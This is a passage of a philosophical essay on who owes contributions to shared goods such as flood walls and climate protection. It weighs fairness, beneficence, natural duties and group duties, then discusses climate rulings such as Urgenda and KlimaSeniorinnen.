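Nozick objects that the principle would let other people impose obligations on us simply by benefiting us. He imagines neighbours who set up a public-address system and assign each adult a day to run the entertainment. You have sometimes enjoyed the broadcasts, but you never agreed to take part. He thinks you surely have no obligation to give up your day when it comes.

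Most defenders of fairness accept his verdict and deny that the principle implies otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two explanations. Richard Dagger says that passively receiving a benefit does not make someone a participant in a cooperative practice. George Klosko, who has defended the principle at greatest length, says that the benefits are too slight to create a duty. Dagger's explanation would also excuse people who do nothing except live behind a flood wall, but Klosko's would not, because the wall's protection is far from trivial.

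A. John Simmons holds that people must accept a benefit, not merely receive it, before they owe anything in return. This requirement is easy to apply when a scheme can exclude people. If Alice goes to a potluck supper without a dish and eats what her neighbours brought, she has accepted their food and treated them unfairly. A household behind a flood wall, however, cannot decline its protection. Simmons allows that people can accept a public good if they think it worth the burden of contributing and know that a cooperative scheme provides it. But he doubts that many citizens meet the second condition, because they tend to see public services as something they buy from the government with their taxes. He also thinks modern states are too large and impersonal to count as cooperative schemes.

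Dagger replies that very many people fall between the passive recipient and the fully aware participant. They actively take part in a cooperative practice without ordinarily realising that they are incurring an obligation. This seems true of someone who votes, uses the courts and reports a leak in the flood wall.

Published research fits Simmons's requirement better than a flood wall does, although both may be public goods. A wall protects people even while they sleep, but a factory benefits from a study of its chemical only if its managers read the results and decide to rely on them. If the managers know that the other factories paid for the study under a joint scheme, and think it worth its price, they have accepted the benefit in nearly the same way that Alice accepted her supper.

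### Goods that people cannot do without

Klosko drops the requirement of acceptance for the most important public goods. In his view, a scheme creates obligations for everyone who benefits from it if it meets three conditions:

1. The good is worth the effort that recipients must make to provide it.
2. The good is presumptively beneficial, meaning that we may assume nobody can live a satisfactory life without it.
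3. The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

Klosko's main example is national defence. Anne needs it and receives it through the burdensome efforts of her fellow citizens. We may presume that she would have sought it out, even if it demanded a lot of her, if that were the only way to get it. Klosko uses this presumption only to answer Nozick's worry that she might never have wanted the benefit. On his view, she has to contribute because others have carried a burden from which she benefits, not because she has hypothetically consented.

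The sea wall meets the first condition because each resident gains more than she pays, and it meets the second if it prevents people from drowning. The man on the hill gains nothing, so he owes nothing on this basis. A concert hall fails the second condition however much most people enjoy it. Several of the goods that Raz discussed, such as a cultured society, presumably fail it too. This kind of fairness is therefore most useful for protective goods, where the case for an individual right was already strongest.

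Garrett Cullity takes a different approach in *Moral Free Riding* (1995). Roughly, he thinks that free-riding on a public good is unfair when contributors are better off with the scheme that provides it than without it, a general practice of paying for such schemes would not make people worse off, and the free-rider has no legitimate moral objection to the scheme. Under these conditions, the free-rider claims a privilege that he could not extend to everybody else. In one of Cullity's cases, enterprising elves repair a person's shoes overnight without being asked and then send a bill. Refusing to pay is not unfair, even if the repair is excellent, because a general practice of paying for unrequested services would leave most people worse off.

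Unlike Klosko's second condition, Cullity's conditions do not require the good to be indispensable. The factories could survive without the study by switching to the safe substitute, so the study fails Klosko's condition but could still meet Cullity's. Cullity's conditions are also a better guide to Nozick's broadcasts, since a neighbour may reasonably object to a practice in which any group with a loudspeaker can claim a day of his time.

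Another objection is that the fairness principle favours whatever scheme already exists. A flood wall may benefit people overall even if a restored marsh that nobody considered would have benefited them more. Calvin Normore calls the principle "powerfully conservative" for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people who owe something to an existing enterprise may still try to change it. A resident can pay for the wall while campaigning for the marsh, although the money already spent on the wall will make her campaign harder.

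### Is fairness doing the work?

Klosko's appeal to indispensable goods is open to another objection. If nobody can live well without a good, perhaps everyone should help provide it for that reason, regardless of fairness. Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green all suspect that Klosko relies on a natural duty, one that people have regardless of what they have done or received. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* raises the same suspicion about one of his early cases, in which a mutual-protection scheme forms around a man who finds taking part too burdensome.

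Klosko replies with variations on his example. Community C protects Anne, who does not contribute. Ben does not contribute either, but he lives outside the protected area. C's members have a much stronger complaint against Anne than against Ben. Carl lives in D-land, whose people defend him, and he owes his contribution to them, not to C. If the duty were only to help supply other people with defence, it should make no difference that Anne receives hers from C.

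He adds that duties to help others usually lapse when helping would require a great sacrifice. Someone who lets a man drown in a pool to save her shoes deserves severe condemnation, but someone who doesn't enter a collapsing building to rescue a trapped person probably does not. Yet states demand heavy taxes and sometimes military service. Reciprocity can explain these demands, because each person has already benefited from similar burdens that others bore.

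These cases show convincingly that receiving a benefit affects what one owes and to whom. They do not answer Green's objection that the ban on free-riding gives nobody a reason to enter a scheme in the first place. Klosko says that the question does not arise for public goods, since people receive them without entering anything. That is true once somebody supplies the good, but each of his communities already has an army or lives near a community that has one. A community with no defence at all contains no free-riders, so if its members have a duty to create one, fairness does not explain that duty.

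### Beneficence as a shared project

Beneficence does not depend on what anyone has already done. If a wall would be worth more to the residents than it costs, their well-being is a reason to build it even if nobody has started building.

The usual objection to a strong duty of beneficence is that it could take over a person's life. In *The Demands of Beneficence* (1993), Liam Murphy answers this objection by treating beneficence as a shared project. Each person must do her part, but she need not sacrifice more than she would if everyone did theirs, so other people's failures do not increase her duty. This view suits shared goods well. One household's £500 looks like a poor way to help anyone because it does very little for any one neighbour, but it is a sensible share of a project that protects the whole town.

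Beneficence can justify a duty to contribute to something, but it doesn't easily explain why that should be the town's wall or why the town's residents should be the ones to fund it. Five million pounds might do more good if the town spent it on vaccines abroad, and foreigners have as much reason as the residents to care about people's well-being.

Christopher Wellman tries to narrow the duty by comparing it to rescue. He argues that everyone would be in grave danger without a state, that only coordination backed by force can remove the danger, and that each citizen must therefore do a fair share of the rescue by obeying the law. Klosko objects that this duty is more like charity. A rescuer faces a particular person in an emergency, whereas the danger of social collapse is permanent and threatens every society, so one could apparently choose whom to help, as with charity.

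The two also disagree about how to measure a citizen's sacrifice. Wellman says that it is what she gives the state minus what she gains from it, so the real sacrifice is small. Klosko answers that she may subtract only the benefits that depend on her own contribution, and in a large society hardly any do. In the sea wall example, a resident who pays £500 has £800 worth of protection, but only 8p of it depends on her payment, so by Klosko's measure her net sacrifice is £499.92.

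Wellman could use Murphy's approach to avoid this problem. If beneficence is a shared project, we can assess the sacrifice it requires from the group as a whole. The residents together gain more than they spend, so they sacrifice nothing on balance. This only helps if people do share the project. A lifeboat crew clearly shares one, but it is less obvious that 10,000 strangers do just because they could all benefit from the same wall.

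Wellman objects that Klosko's version of fairness is paternalistic because it forces people to pay for benefits they have not chosen. Klosko replies that Wellman's samaritan state also decides what people need without asking them, though he admits the parallel is imperfect because that state does not coerce taxpayers for their own good. A stronger reply is that fairness does not coerce them for their own good either. The state makes Anne pay because others have paid for something she enjoys, not because paying is good for her.

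### Supporting and creating just institutions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gave up fairness as a general basis for obeying the law because he thought too few citizens voluntarily accept the state's benefits. He relied instead on a natural duty of justice with two parts. People must comply with just institutions, and do their share in them, when those institutions "exist and apply to us". They must also help establish just institutions where there are none, "at least when this can be done with little cost to ourselves".

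Rawls's duty to help establish institutions partly fills a gap in the theory of fairness. Suppose a coastal region has no authority that could organise flood defence. The duty requires its inhabitants to attend a meeting, sign a petition or pay a modest fee to set one up, but does not clearly require them to spend heavily on it. Klosko points out that the duty to do one's share in existing institutions has no such limit, and that Rawls defends even conscription as a way of protecting citizens' liberties.

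This leaves the question of which institutions "apply" to a person. Simmons argues that justice alone cannot settle it, since many countries may have just institutions and some need help more than one's own. Something else must connect a person to one country's institutions, such as consent or the benefits she receives. Klosko infers that benefits are what make it reasonable for her to accept heavy burdens, and that Rawls's duty, once spelled out, amounts to a duty of fairness. But benefits might determine only where someone has to discharge the duty, while the value of justice still explains why she has it, much as being nearby determines which drowning child a person must rescue.

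Allen Buchanan derives a similar duty from human rights. He holds that everyone must help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic human rights. This is only partly an alternative to grounding the duty in individual rights. If flood protection is necessary for securing the right to life, and Buchanan is right that only institutions can secure that right, then the duty to create an institution that provides flood protection rests on individuals' right to life rather than on a right to a flood wall.

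Kant's view is even closer to the argument from risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to leave the state of nature and enter a lawful condition together. Klosko sets this view aside because it rests on a duty not to commit injustice, but he notes that such a negative duty probably holds up better when fulfilling it is very burdensome. The five factories whose combined releases exceed the river's safe limit are in a similar position. They may not continue their releases without a common rule, and the expense of setting one up does not excuse them.

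### Can rights and shared goods be reduced to each other?

The supposedly collective grounds considered so far have kept turning out to involve individual rights. Every duty to supply a shared good may rest on someone's rights, or rights may be only a means of producing shared goods. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy examines both possibilities in *Individual Rights and Collective Goods* (1989). He uses "collective good" more broadly than Raz. He means anything that nobody can divide into shares and assign to individuals, and that morality or law requires someone to establish or maintain, whether definitively or subject to competing considerations. External security and a clean environment both qualify.

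Alexy considers four ways in which rights and such goods might be related:

1. Every individual right is only a means to shared goods.
2. Every shared good is only a means to individual rights.
3. Shared goods are the same thing as a state of affairs in which people have rights and others respect them.
4. Rights and shared goods are wholly independent.

Alexy finds the first two coherent. Someone could justify property rights solely by the efficiency of an economy with private owners. But an owner would then have no objection whenever taking his land made the economy more efficient. Alexy rejects any system in which all rights are justified this way, because it does not take individuals seriously. He argues that people who try to justify norms to one another must treat each other as partners to be convinced. He concedes that this alone does not commit them to respecting each other outside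 the discussion. He then argues that an autonomous participant would never agree to a social order in which she had no rights for her own sake.

To illustrate the second possibility, he describes two governments that both pursue full employment. One does so only to let people exercise a right to choose their work, while the other also wants social harmony and general prosperity. Their policies may look identical until full employment conflicts with something else. Similarly, a city that cared only about its residents' right to life could move them all to higher ground if that were cheaper than building a flood wall, while a city that also valued the town's survival would have a further reason to build the wall.

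Alexy thinks some shared goods have this further value. Once more basic needs are secure, a state may have a duty to make life in society pleasant and varied, although no individual has a right to this. His argument is that a right is a reason to let its holder enforce it. If each person had a right to a pleasant society, each could enforce the whole good for everyone, because it can't be divided into portions. Democratic politics is usually a better way to decide such matters.

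Alexy's own distinctions weaken this argument. He separates the reasons for a right, the right itself and its enforceability, and insists that a right can exist before anyone decides how to enforce it. So a resident could still have a right even if the drawbacks of individual lawsuits are a reason not to let her sue. His example of the dull city is more persuasive. It is hard to name anyone whose right a city violates by being dull, yet making it less dull seems a proper task for its government.

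The third relation fails as a general account. If a shared good were only a collection of satisfied rights, each person would have her own part of it, and it would not be a shared good. Widespread respect for rights produces trust and willingness to cooperate, but these are goods in addition to the satisfied rights. Rights and shared goods are not completely independent either, since some rights plainly serve shared goods and some shared goods serve rights. Alexy concludes that the two overlap and that neither can fully replace the other.

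They can therefore conflict, and he thinks that whoever resolves the conflict must weigh them. The more a decision sacrifices one, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. If they are equally strong, or it remains unclear which is stronger, individual rights take priority. Suppose a city wants to build its wall across a farmer's field. If the only case for the wall is collective and it exactly balances the farmer's property right, the farmer wins. If residents also have individual rights to protection, there are rights on both sides, so this tie-breaker no longer favours the farmer.

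### What depends on the choice of ground

What grounds the duty also affects who can complain if it is breached, who can release others from it, whether anyone may enforce it, and whether it can require people to start something new.

| Ground | Owed to | Can it be waived? | May it be enforced? | Can it require a new scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual right to the good | Each right-holder | Usually, by each for herself | Usually | Yes, if one person's interest is sufficient |
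| Fairness | Fellow contributors | Yes, if they all agree | Usually | No |
| Beneficence | Nobody in particular | No | Disputed | Yes, within each person's share |
| Natural duty of justice | People generally | Not by any one person | Yes, through just institutions | Yes, at little cost |

Waiver works differently for fairness because the contributors hold the claims. The four factories together could excuse the fifth from paying, perhaps because it is nearly bankrupt. Any one of the four could forgive only the £50,000 it lost because of the refusal. The villagers could not excuse the fifth factory, since it does not owe them the money.

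Enforcing a duty is most controversial when the duty is one of beneficence. Most people think it wrong to jail someone for giving nothing to charity, but Wellman accepts coercion when others are in serious danger and only an enforced scheme can protect them. That view would justify making people fund a sea wall much more easily than a concert hall.

Several grounds can support one duty. Klosko (2004), in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, combines fairness, a natural duty of justice and a "common good" principle, partly because different principles can justify different public services. Different grounds can also apply at different times. Beneficence might lead a few residents to propose a wall, and fairness might explain why their neighbours have to pay for it once work is under way.

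Large contributions are harder to justify before any scheme exists. This is less of a problem in a functioning state, because the council that decides to build a new wall already exists. Residents who have a duty to do their share in it must also pay for its new projects, provided that it acts justly. But suppose the river floods two countries that have no common authority. Neither is free-riding on the other, and Rawls's duty requires only what they can do without much sacrifice. Beneficence requires more, up to each person's share, but doesn't settle whether the money should go to this river. A demanding duty to start a scheme would need an individual or collective right to protection, or evidence that each country is making the other's floods worse.

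## Who owes the contribution, and how much?

Suppose everyone agrees that the people of the two countries along the flooding river have a right to protection, but neither country has built any flood defenses. They still cannot demand a specific payment from anyone, because the right does not determine who should pay or how much.

### Can a right exist before anyone knows who must honour it?

O'Neill objects that nobody can claim a right to goods or services until institutions assign the matching duties. If a stranger assaults a woman on the riverbank, she knows who wronged her, but if nobody builds flood defences, she cannot pick out a wrongdoer from the millions of people who might have helped.

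Stephanie Collins (2016), in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, breaks the objection into three conditions. People can claim a good as a human right only if:

1. Some agent or agents owe the good to each person, and wrong her if they do not see that she gets it.
2. They owe it whatever particular institutions happen to exist.
3. She, or someone acting for her, may use threats or coercion to obtain it.

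No agent can supply food or health care to everyone who needs it, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If each agent may choose whom to help, no particular person can complain about not being chosen. Even locally, there may be no capable agent. Collins gives the example of health care in Gaza, where medical equipment has to cross borders that Egypt and Israel help to control, so perhaps no single authority can guarantee adequate care.

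The second condition applies only to human rights, the rights people have simply as human beings. A resident with a claim against her own city can point to an existing institution, so the objection is much more serious for the river than for the sea wall.

Henry Shue, in *Basic Rights* (1980), held that every basic right, not only a right to goods, involves three duties: to avoid depriving people, to protect them and to aid them. Along the river, nobody may breach an embankment, someone must stop people who try to, and someone must help those whom the water reaches. The right against assault likewise needs police and courts. Human rights bodies use a similar division, "respect, protect, and fulfil", which Phillips (2020) describes in *The Structure of Human Rights* as almost a mantra.

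Collins accepts that protection against assault raises the same problem, but points out that the woman can still claim non-interference from everyone. Shue's division therefore reduces O'Neill's problem but does not fully solve it. Each person can comply with the duty to avoid depriving others without waiting for an institution, so only the duties to protect and to aid need to be allocated.

The philosopher John Tasioulas replies more directly that a right can exist before anyone can claim it. Raz's remarks about education support him, since Raz thinks we can recognise children's right to it before settling who must provide it. But Raz also complained, in a passage Preda quotes, that writers on human rights often explain why something is valuable to the right-holder but hardly try to show why others have duties. Preda distinguishes a general right, which may ground various duties or none,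 from a specific claim whose content matches somebody's duty. If Tasioulas is correct, the people along the river already have the general right, but they still need a specific claim before they can bill anyone.

Adam Etinson argues in *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* that claimability depends on more than identifying who has the duty, and that abstract rights are therefore the natural target of O'Neill's objection. For example, a woman who knows that her government owes her "protection", but not whether this means a wall, a restored marsh or a siren, cannot demand any of them in particular.

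Elizabeth Ashford suggests that a group of agents may be responsible for many violations of human rights even when nobody can match a particular victim to a particular perpetrator. Collins objects that some members may have done their part or more, and that it would be false to say they wronged anyone. Ashford's suggestion is most convincing when every member contributed to the harm, as the five factories did when they contaminated the village's wells.

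A more promising reply is that the right first requires people to create an institution that can assign the other duties. In *Individuals, society and the world*, Cripps defends a collective duty of this kind, to set up a global institution to tackle climate change. Each person along the river would then have something to do at once, such as pressing for a joint flood authority.

Collins argues that such preliminary duties give each person a claim to fair consideration from every agent, not a claim to the good itself. The agent must reason sensibly about how to help provide the good, must not treat the claimant inequitably in that reasoning, and must then act on the conclusion. If two measures are equally good or cannot be compared, the agent should choose between them at random rather than on a whim. A person might still have no flood protection after every agent has done this, but on Collins's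 account nobody would have violated that person's human rights.

### Can an unorganised crowd have a duty?

If there is a duty to create a flood authority, someone must have that duty before the authority exists. The people along the river have no council, budget or way of voting, and none of them can create the authority alone.

Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group is an agent only if it is sufficiently organised. An unorganised crowd therefore has no such duty, but its members have individual duties to take steps towards forming a collective, which then acquires the duty to act. In her later book *Group Duties*, she argues that each member must respond to the others with the aim of producing the outcome or forming the collective, provided no other group is better able to help.

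Bill Wringe holds that an unorganised group, even humanity as a whole, can itself have a duty. Suppose two strangers can save a drowning toddler only by working together. Wringe argues that each has a duty to start cooperating because the pair has a duty to save the child. Collins answers that the pair need not have a duty, because the value of the child's life and a good chance that the other stranger will join in are enough to explain each stranger's duty. David Miller sides with Wringe. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, he says it is hard to make sense of a duty to organise except as a way of carrying out a duty of rescue that the bystanders already have.

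Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks that individuals can hold a duty jointly without being organised, and she gives more weight to what they know than to how their group is structured. In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, she describes a trail ride on which one rider fell badly and her two companions saw, without any formal procedure, that they had to help her together. This account is harder to apply to thousands of strangers along a river, who may not know what the others are willing to do.

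All three accounts require each person to do something about the river, but they differ in how they justify contributions that have almost no effect. One person's lifetime emissions have no discernible effect on the climate, so it is hard to find a freestanding duty to reduce them. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, replies that reducing them may still be that person's part of a collective duty. A resident's £500 payment, which brings each neighbour only 8p of protection, could be a duty for the same reason. If Collins is right, this justification applies only once the residents have organised.

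A collective duty does not determine anyone's share. Humanity's duty to limit global warming to 2°C does not imply that each person has a duty to limit it to 2°C. Schulz compares this to ten guests who have a joint claim to a birthday cake. Each guest is entitled to a tenth only if the cake should be divided equally, which is a further moral premise. Schulz calls such a premise a distributive scheme.

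A group that knows exactly which tasks need doing still needs a scheme for assigning them. In another of Schulz's examples, a student society has a duty to organise a protest, which requires obtaining permits, running a publicity campaign and painting a banner. Its three members can take one task each in six different ways, or one member can do all three.

Wringe proposes that people should play their part in whatever pattern of action the others are likely to follow. Collins objects that two incompatible patterns may be equally likely. She thinks members should help their group settle on a set of roles but, as Schulz notes, she does not say which set. Schwenkenbecher treats this question as secondary, because an unfair division of burdens need not cancel the collective duty. Treating it as secondary is plausible when someone is drowning, but much less plausible when people have years to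 plan and pay for a wall.

Organisations often seem to avoid the problem of deciding who owes what because they solved it earlier. A lifeboat crew can launch without discussion because each member already has a position, whereas bystanders who find an empty lifeboat have to decide who will steer. A city's tax code similarly fixes what each resident pays towards the city wall, but the people who wrote it had to choose how to divide the cost, and residents can ask whether that division is fair.

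### Four ways to divide the bill

Miller tries to supply the missing premises with an account of remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right. In a passage Brooks quotes, he calls it "morally intolerable" to let remediable suffering continue, and infers that we must hold some person or collective responsible for relieving it. To decide whom, he looks for connections between potential helpers and the people in need. An agent may have caused the problem, be morally to blame for it, have benefited from whatever produced it, be able to fix it, or belong to the same community as those who suffer. None of these connections takes priority in every case.

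The people who caused a problem, those who benefited from what caused it and those most able to pay can be different people. Suppose 10,000 residents need a £5 million sea wall because a gravel company dredged away the beach that used to break the waves. The company made a loss and has almost no money left. Its cheap gravel saved 5,000 inland residents £2,000 each when they built their houses. The other 5,000 residents live on the seafront, got none of the gravel and earn twice as much as the inland residents.

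| Basis for dividing the cost | Gravel company | Each seafront resident | Each inland resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | £5,000,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Benefit from the dredging | £0 | £0 | £1,000 |
| Capacity, measured by income | £0 | £667 | £333 |
| Community, in equal shares | £0 | £500 | £500 |

Assigning the contribution by blame could give yet another answer. If the council licensed the dredging after its engineers had warned against it, the council may be more at fault than the company.

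In this table, "benefit" means gain from the dredging, not from the wall. Fairness among contributors concerns gain from the wall, so it could hardly require an inland resident to pay £1,000 for protection worth £800. A duty to give up an undeserved gain could require that payment, because the gravel saved her £2,000. Two people who agree that "those who benefit should pay" may therefore disagree about how much she owes.

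Membership of the town may explain why its residents should pay before strangers do, but the residents must still choose how to divide the cost. They could divide it equally or by income.

Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that Miller's theory may let states escape the duty to remedy deprivation they caused and are to blame for. In the gravel company example, the residents pay for damage the company did if their capacity and community ties outweigh the company's causal role.

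The objection is much weaker if we separate who must act now from who should finally pay. The residents cannot wait for a nearly bankrupt company while the sea comes in, but they can build the wall and keep a claim against the company for whatever it can repay. Miller takes a similar view of a lifeguard who keeps eating his lunch while someone is drowning. A bystander who makes the rescue instead can demand that the lifeguard compensate her for her costs.

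### When half the residents refuse to pay

Even if the shares are fair, some residents may refuse to pay. If the city cannot make them, the others have to find more money or do without the wall.

| Residents who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £500 | £300 |
| 8,000 | £625 | £175 |
| 6,250 | £800 | £0 |
| 5,000 | £1,000 | −£200 |

If 8,000 people pay, they unfairly cover for the rest, but each is still better off than with no wall. If only 5,000 pay, each pays £1,000 for a benefit of £800. The wall is still worth building for the town as a whole, but the payers lose £1 million in total, while those who refuse gain £4 million.

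Murphy treats beneficence as a shared project, so each willing resident owes no more than the £500 she would owe if everyone paid. Together they would raise £2.5 million. If benefits rise evenly with spending, this money buys everyone £400 worth of protection. If the wall is useless until finished, the money buys nothing, and on his view we cannot require the willing residents to pay for the rest.

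Miller reaches a similar limit by a different argument. In one example, Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car, promise to return it in perfect condition, and accidentally damage it. Each owes half the cost of the repair, and Charles does not become liable for Ben's half if Ben refuses to pay. Miller applies the same reasoning to five bystanders and five drowning people. If a fair division gives each bystander one person to save and four bystanders walk away, the fifth has no duty of justice to save all five.

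Miller thinks that the fifth bystander, having saved one person, has a very strong reason to save the others if the burden is not excessive, and may well have a humanitarian duty to do so. But he would not wrong the people he leaves, and others generally may not force him to continue. Murphy argues that it is unfair to ask people to do more, whereas Miller argues that the bystanders who left remain responsible for the other four people.

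*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, argues that it is also unfair for people in desperate need to suffer for others' moral failings, and that they would suffer far more than the people asked to help. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023) accepts that it is unfair to leave extra work to people who do their share, but concludes that they must do it anyway. People who do not do their share then wrong both those they fail to help and those who cover for them. In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, Stemplowska defends what she calls the responsive view in the case of protecting refugees. On this view, others may enforce the duty to take up the slack under certain conditions.

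The critics seem right about the drowning people. Miller explains a lone rescuer's duty partly by the victim's complete dependence on him. Once four bystanders have gone, the remaining victims depend just as completely on the fifth. Miller answers that the others fail to help only by choice, and that principles of justice set out how we should act on the assumption that everyone will follow them. This explains why the other four are to blame, but not why their victims should lose a claim on the one person who can still save them at reasonable cost.

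The sea wall is different because the people who need it are also the people who should pay for it. Suppose its benefits rise in proportion to spending and the 5,000 willing residents have each paid £500. If they each paid another £500, they would complete the wall and give every resident a further £400 of protection. The willing residents would each get back less than they spent, and half of the £4 million of extra protection would go to those who refused to pay. Those who refused can hardly complain that the others will not buy it for them. The case for covering the shortfall is much stronger if children or people too poor to pay live behind the wall, since they would suffer from a refusal they had no part in.

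The city should try to collect from those who refuse before anyone asks the willing residents for more. Miller says that someone who can force a rescue should force the lifeguard before considering whether to force a bystander. If the willing residents do pay £1,000 each, each has a good claim to recover £500 from those who refused.

### From a right to one firm's debt

The five factories that contaminated the village's wells give the villagers a strong case for a £1 million study. Suppose the villagers ask one of the factories for £200,000. On Collins's account, a firm is organised enough to have duties of its own, although the five firms together are not. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, argue for parity between the obligations of organised groups and those of individuals, which would allow a firm to owe repair for past harm much as a person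 can. Even if the villagers have a right to the study, they must still establish four things about this factory:

1. It has a connection to the problem that can support a duty to pay, such as having released the chemical or profited from its use.
2. Some defensible scheme makes its share £200,000. Equal shares would do so, but a division by causal contribution would make it £500,000 for a factory that released half the chemical and £50,000 for one that released a twentieth.
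3. It still owes that amount, or owes more, if the other factories do not pay.
4. There is somebody to whom it can pay the money and who will use it to produce the study.

The third point depends on why the factory has a duty. If it is only a bystander with money to spare, Miller's limit has some appeal. If it helped to cause the harm, the case for making it cover the others' shares is stronger. Many legal systems hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of a loss they caused together, and leave them to recover the money from one another. Miller's case of the borrowed car suggests instead that each owes only his own share, but it is doubtful whether Mary should have to pursue Ben for half the repair bill when she could ask Charles for all of it and leave him to recover Ben's half.

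If there is no joint fund and nobody has commissioned a study, £200,000 from one factory may achieve nothing. The factory's immediate duty may then be to propose a scheme to the other four, disclose what it released so that they can calculate shares, and commit to paying if they agree. It could break that duty by ignoring the other factories' invitation to a meeting, even if nobody could yet say how much it owed.

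## What have courts made of individual rights to shared protection?

A court asked for an order against a particular defendant has to grant or refuse it, so judges usually can't leave that party's share of the duty undecided, as philosophers can. Climate lawsuits are the fullest attempt so far to derive from individual rights a duty to protect a public good. The main judgments differ over who may bring a claim and how much the defendant must do.

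### A national target based on two individual rights

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for reducing its greenhouse gas emissions too slowly. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order that the State cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect the right to life and the right to private and family life. Under these articles, a state that knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people must take suitable measures against it. The court read "immediate" to mean that the risk threatens people directly, so a danger decades away can still qualify.

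The State objected that the two articles guarantee only individual rights and do not protect society as a whole. The court replied that they also protect the population of a threatened region. It added that Urgenda could sue on behalf of all Dutch residents because their interests were similar enough to be pooled.

Pooling could mean either that each resident has a complete claim and the foundation brings millions of identical claims at once, or that the residents have only a collective right. The court's wording favours the first reading, since the court praised pooling as an efficient form of legal protection and described the residents as victims. But it never applied anything like the sufficiency test. It based the State's duty on a grave risk to many people, and did not ask whether the danger to one of them would justify changing a national economy. Someone who thinks only a collective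 right could support the target can therefore accept the whole outcome.

The Convention contains no emissions figures, so the court used other sources to set one. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, described a scenario for limiting warming to 2°C in which developed countries cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. Governments repeatedly endorsed that range at climate conferences. The Netherlands aimed for 30 per cent until 2011, then switched to an EU-wide target of 20 per cent without explaining why that was enough. Its later plans assumed a steady decline to 2050, which would have meant a cut of 28 per cent by 2020. The court set the minimum at 25 per cent, the bottom of the range, and let the State choose the measures. It said that dividing up reductions is normally a political task, and that judges may set a minimum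 only in clear-cut cases.

The State also argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the problem and that other countries might not do their share. The court answered that if this defence succeeded, every country could use it to escape responsibility. It added that the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming becomes dangerous, so every reduction helps a little. The court's first answer resembles the contractualist's objection to letting every resident refuse to pay for a sea wall. That answer supports a duty to contribute, but does not show that one person's interest is enough to justify the duty.

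The court explained why each country is responsible for its own part by citing a United Nations commentary on states that separately discharge pollutants into the same river. It also relied on the principle that countries must not harm one another. The Dutch duty therefore resembles that of the five factories, which had to limit what they released, but it is also a duty to protect. The court accepted that Articles 2 and 8 can require measures that soften the effects of climate change, such as higher dikes. It rejected the State's appeal to such measures because nobody had shown that they could adequately prevent the worst consequences.

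### A right that individuals could not enforce themselves

The Urgenda foundation could not have taken its complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, because it was not itself a potential victim. That court changed its approach to associations in April 2024, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*. Four women and a Swiss association had complained that Switzerland was doing too little about warming that affected their health and living conditions, according to the court's summary, *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*.

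The court held that Article 8 gives individuals a right to effective protection by the state from serious adverse effects of climate change. It then rejected all four women's complaints. To count as a victim, a person had to be exposed to these effects with high intensity and have a pressing need for individual protection, and none of the women met this especially demanding test. The association could sue without showing that any of its members met it.

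The judges were trying to avoid complaints brought purely in the public interest, which the Convention does not permit. Climate change affects everybody, so an ordinary test might have let almost anyone in Europe sue. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* supports letting associations bring cases but argues that the judgment effectively excludes individual victims.

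Alexy distinguishes having a right from being able to enforce it. On that distinction, the women may have had the right that the court described and lacked only the power to bring a case, so the right is not necessarily collective just because only the association could enforce it. The victim test also differs from the sufficiency test, because under the victim test a court considers how badly a person is affected without comparing her interest with the burden of protecting her.

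The court found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, partly because it had not quantified a national limit on its emissions. The court did not set that limit itself. Under the judgment, states have little freedom to decide whether to commit to fighting climate change, but much more freedom to choose how. The Swiss government therefore had to work out its own share and be able to justify it, whereas the Dutch court had set a minimum for the Dutch government.

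In a newer Dutch case, also about targets, Greenpeace sued on behalf of residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and won in January 2026. *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in November the appeal court refused to suspend the State's obligation to draft binding national targets.

### Duties owed to the international community

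In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, which handles disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the United Nations General Assembly. No individual was a claimant. The judges held unanimously that states have binding obligations to protect the climate system, though the opinion itself is not binding. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, these obligations come from climate treaties, customary law, other environmental treaties, the law of the sea and human rights law.

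Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that states owe it to the international community as a whole to prevent significant harm across borders. A state can therefore breach this obligation without anyone having to identify whose right it violated. Human rights are one source of states' obligations, alongside several others. This fits the view that individual rights and collective grounds can support the same duty.

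The judges set no national percentages. According to the American Society of International Law, they concluded that parties to the Paris climate agreement must act with due diligence, in line with their differing responsibilities and capabilities. Two of Miller's grounds for assigning responsibility, causal contribution and capacity, thus appear in the law, but the opinion contains no formula for combining them.

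### Why Shell had a duty of care

The defendants in these cases were states, which already tax and regulate people on behalf of everyone. Milieudefensie (the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth) and several other organisations tried to establish a similar duty for the oil company Shell. They wanted it to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent between 2019 and 2030, or failing that by 35 or 25 per cent. A district court ordered the 45 per cent cut in 2021. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order but agreed that Shell has an obligation to counter dangerous climate change.

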